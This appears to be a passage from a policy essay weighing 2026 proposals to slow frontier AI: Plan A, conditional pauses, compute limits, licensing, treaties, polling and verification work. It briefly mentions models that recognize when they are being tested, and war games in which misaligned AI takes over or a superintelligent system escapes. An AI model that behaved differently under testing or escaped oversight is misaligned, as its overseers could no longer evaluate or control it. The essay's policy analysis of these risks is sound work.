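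In July, Kokotajlo and five coauthors published a different proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It describes "Plan A," a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Coauthor Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so."

Plan A has four principles. Countries would prevent AI research from accelerating itself, and companies would publish how they train their models. Other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up, so that nobody gained a monopoly. Finally, progress would be reversible. AI would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there until researchers solved alignment. Progress would be slower than under the alternative, but Plan A still predicts that the economy would roughly double every year.

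Reversibility matters because chips pile up during a slowdown. Kokotajlo says a country that is one year from superintelligence when it signs in 2029 might be only a month away if the agreement collapses in 2033, because it would have so many more chips. Each side would therefore be able to disable or destroy the other's new data centers. One method, which MIRI also suggests, is a remote shutoff that lets each country disable the other's chips. Another is to build American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival's troops could easily reach them. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to the second method.

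The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does happen, but supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Neither estimate covers how much a campaign could change the chance of adoption, which is what a potential campaigner most needs to know.

The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop "Plan S". hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the project as saying that people should prefer a stop if they think the agreement would be stable and that training more capable models early on would do little for safety. The project thinks that even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within a decade. Kokotajlo said that evidence of deals lasting for decades would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S. The summary cites the START nuclear treaties,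 which collapsed after thirty years, as a warning that no treaty lasts forever, though thirty years would be three times as long as Plan A's slowdown.

### Pausing later, or starting at home

Supporters of a conditional pause would let development continue until tests show that models are close to dangerous. *Pause For Thought* calls one version a "surgical pause." Researchers would have better models to study than if development stopped now, and companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. If American companies were two years ahead of China, they could spend almost two years on safety and still finish first.

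The problem with a conditional pause is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is. Models that recognize when they are being tested have made this harder to judge since 2023. Someone also has to decide that the condition has been met, and after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI made that decision about its own models. A campaign for a conditional pause should therefore demand an independent judge as well as a threshold.

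Kokotajlo changed his mind about the order of events after publishing Plan A, in which the deal with China comes first. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. American negotiators would be more convincing if their country had already made some sacrifices, and the public would benefit even if the talks failed. Regulating at home first would also be safer if there is less time than expected.

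His main suggestion for a domestic rule is to make frontier companies cut the share of their computing power used for research and training from perhaps half to 20 percent, and use the other 80 percent to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, and that a regulator could enforce it without much expertise. He calls these ideas tentative.

Like Bodkin's licensing plan, this proposal assumes that Chinese progress depends on American progress. Kokotajlo points to public information, leaks, spying and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The licensing campaign in the example looks much better if he is right, but China catches up if he is wrong. He accepts that it would catch up a little in any case.

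The Institute for Progress would prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. It thinks automated AI research could be dangerous but that the evidence is too uncertain to justify slowing down now. Under its "if-then" version of pacing, the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too risky. If companies crossed those limits, the government would encourage them to move chips and people into safety research or useful products.

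The institute also sets conditions for anything the government does in the meantime. Policies should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the use of existing AI, and be worth having even if the danger never appears. They should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. A halt fails most of these conditions, while a licensing law could meet them, depending on how Congress wrote it.

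### Can a campaign make things worse?

Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would backfire. *Pause For Thought* quotes her predictions that the least careful researchers would move to countries without a pause, that illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad, and that companies would exploit loopholes. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Matthew Barnett worried instead that a temporary pause might never end. He cited nuclear power, where he thought strict regulation had effectively stopped the construction of new plants for decades.

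Belrose's objections are strongest against a pause by one country or a few, and they imply that a partial treaty may be worse than no treaty. They are weaker against an agreement that includes China and tracks chips, though she doubted that governments would ever reach one.

The AI Futures Project has seen something similar in its war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About 10 of roughly 100 games began with an informal US-China understanding, and these went much better on average. But in one of them, the governments cut computing power without looking at how companies used it. Researchers had little access to AI and made little progress on alignment. Then a new administration lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. Games are weak evidence about what real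 governments would do, but they can help negotiators find gaps in a plan.

Another objection is that campaigns alert governments to AI's power. A president who hears that AI could take over the world may decide to build it first. This objection was more serious in 2023 than it is now, because Washington and Beijing already treat AI as a strategic technology. How a campaign makes its case still matters, because a leader who expects to control superintelligence has a reason to race.

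Public pressure can also produce bad policy. Companies may choose safety work that looks good over work that helps, and politicians may prefer simple bans. The Institute for Progress fears a ban on new data centers, which would slow AI research but also leave less computing power for useful applications. It sees this as a reason to prepare better policies before the public demands action.

### Does public opinion help?

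*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Bessent's argument may therefore carry less weight with voters than it does in Washington.

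This is much less than a mandate for either policy. People can think that AI is moving too fast without wanting a halt, a license or a treaty. They also have other worries. In February, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 percent named job losses. A politician could respond to the concern about electricity costs by opposing a local data center, without doing anything about frontier models.

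Distrust of government is a bigger obstacle for licensing. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 63 percent of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. A treaty campaign also has to overcome this distrust, because the federal government would carry out the treaty.

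### What past campaigns achieved

The best-known AI campaign is the March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused. A few months later, the organizers of the online debate couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. *Pause For Thought* calls the letter a compromise that nobody really supported, signed by people who wanted several different things. A vague demand can attract many signatures but gives a government little to act on. The 2026 employee statement on pacing has the same weakness.

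Campaigners for state regulation have won laws such as California's S.B. 53, but these were weaker than they wanted. Someone using the arithmetic above should therefore use the effectiveness of the law likely to pass. A strong licensing law might remove 7 percent of the risk, but if lawmakers weaken it to a disclosure rule that removes 1 percent, the campaign's score falls from 0.07 to 0.01.

Treaty campaigns have a mixed record. The campaign to ban landmines began in 1992 and won a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. An AI treaty without those countries would be almost worthless. The American nuclear freeze movement filled New York's Central Park in 1982 but did not win a freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, and historians still disagree about how much credit the movement deserves.

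Any campaign for federal action also has to deal with President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. A licensing law needs his signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A formal treaty needs a president willing to negotiate it and a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### How the incidents of 2026 changed policy

Incidents moved officials much more than they moved the public. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent holding that view in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent after the Hugging Face break-in. The pollsters asked different questions, so small differences between their results mean little, but a majority already held this view before the year's main incidents.

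The government changed much faster. By June, an administration that had spent more than a year dismantling AI rules was restricting Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging because it shows a government can abandon its position quickly. He advises people to argue for the best policies, even if politicians won't consider them yet.

The episode also shows how unprepared governments respond. Officials used an existing power, and no new law followed. The main response to the Hugging Face break-in was the voluntary White House Accord. Calls for a halt have continued, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman asking how many more warnings from AI engineers it will take before Congress regulates the industry.

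In Kokotajlo's war games, American and Chinese leaders quite often agree to shut down AI, but usually only after a superintelligent system has escaped. A campaign could have most of its effect by getting a workable law or treaty ready before the next serious incident. This favors detailed proposals over petitions, and a proposal can be worth writing even if it is unlikely to be adopted now.

### Work that helps either way

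Some projects would be useful under a license or a treaty.

| Work | Use under licensing | Use under an international agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI chips | Finds developers who never applied | Lets a government show its rival where its chips are |
| Testing verification devices in real data centers | Lets a regulator check what a developer declared | Lets foreign inspectors check it without learning secrets |
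| Hiring technical staff at CAISI | Provides people who can judge a safety case | Provides people who can negotiate limits and inspect |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Reveals broken license conditions | Reveals violations that inspectors missed |
| Agreeing on danger thresholds | Tells a regulator when to suspend a license | Tells both countries when to slow down |

These projects could be a better investment than either campaign. Suppose, in another invented example, that a treaty has a 5 percent chance of adoption and a licensing law has a 30 percent chance. If better verification made each policy remove half a percentage point more of the risk, the work would score 0.175 points (5% × 0.5 + 30% × 0.5), about three times as much as the treaty campaign. Preparation scores well because it benefits from other people's campaigns. It would score lower than both campaigns if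 it improved the policies by only a tenth of a point, and it would be worth nothing if governments adopted neither policy.

Much of this work is cheap by industry standards. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about half the cost of Larkspur's single training run. It also proposes shared sites for testing verification hardware, prizes for people who develop it, and one fully verifiable data center. Kokotajlo estimates that monitoring devices would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

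Better reporting is just as urgent. According to the institute, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports on models that companies use only internally, including models that can speed up AI research without being instructed to.

Some of what supporters call preparation doesn't help both approaches. The Institute for Progress also recommends tighter chip controls to extend America's lead, which would give the United States more time and bargaining power. Fist and Khan set out the institute's case in a shorter article, and one reader objected that extending the lead could mean accelerating the research that pacing is meant to restrain. The institute can reply that export controls slow China without speeding up American companies. But Kokotajlo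 thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because they led to smuggling. If Beijing doesn't know where the smuggled chips are, it can't prove that it is complying with an agreement, even if it wants one. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.
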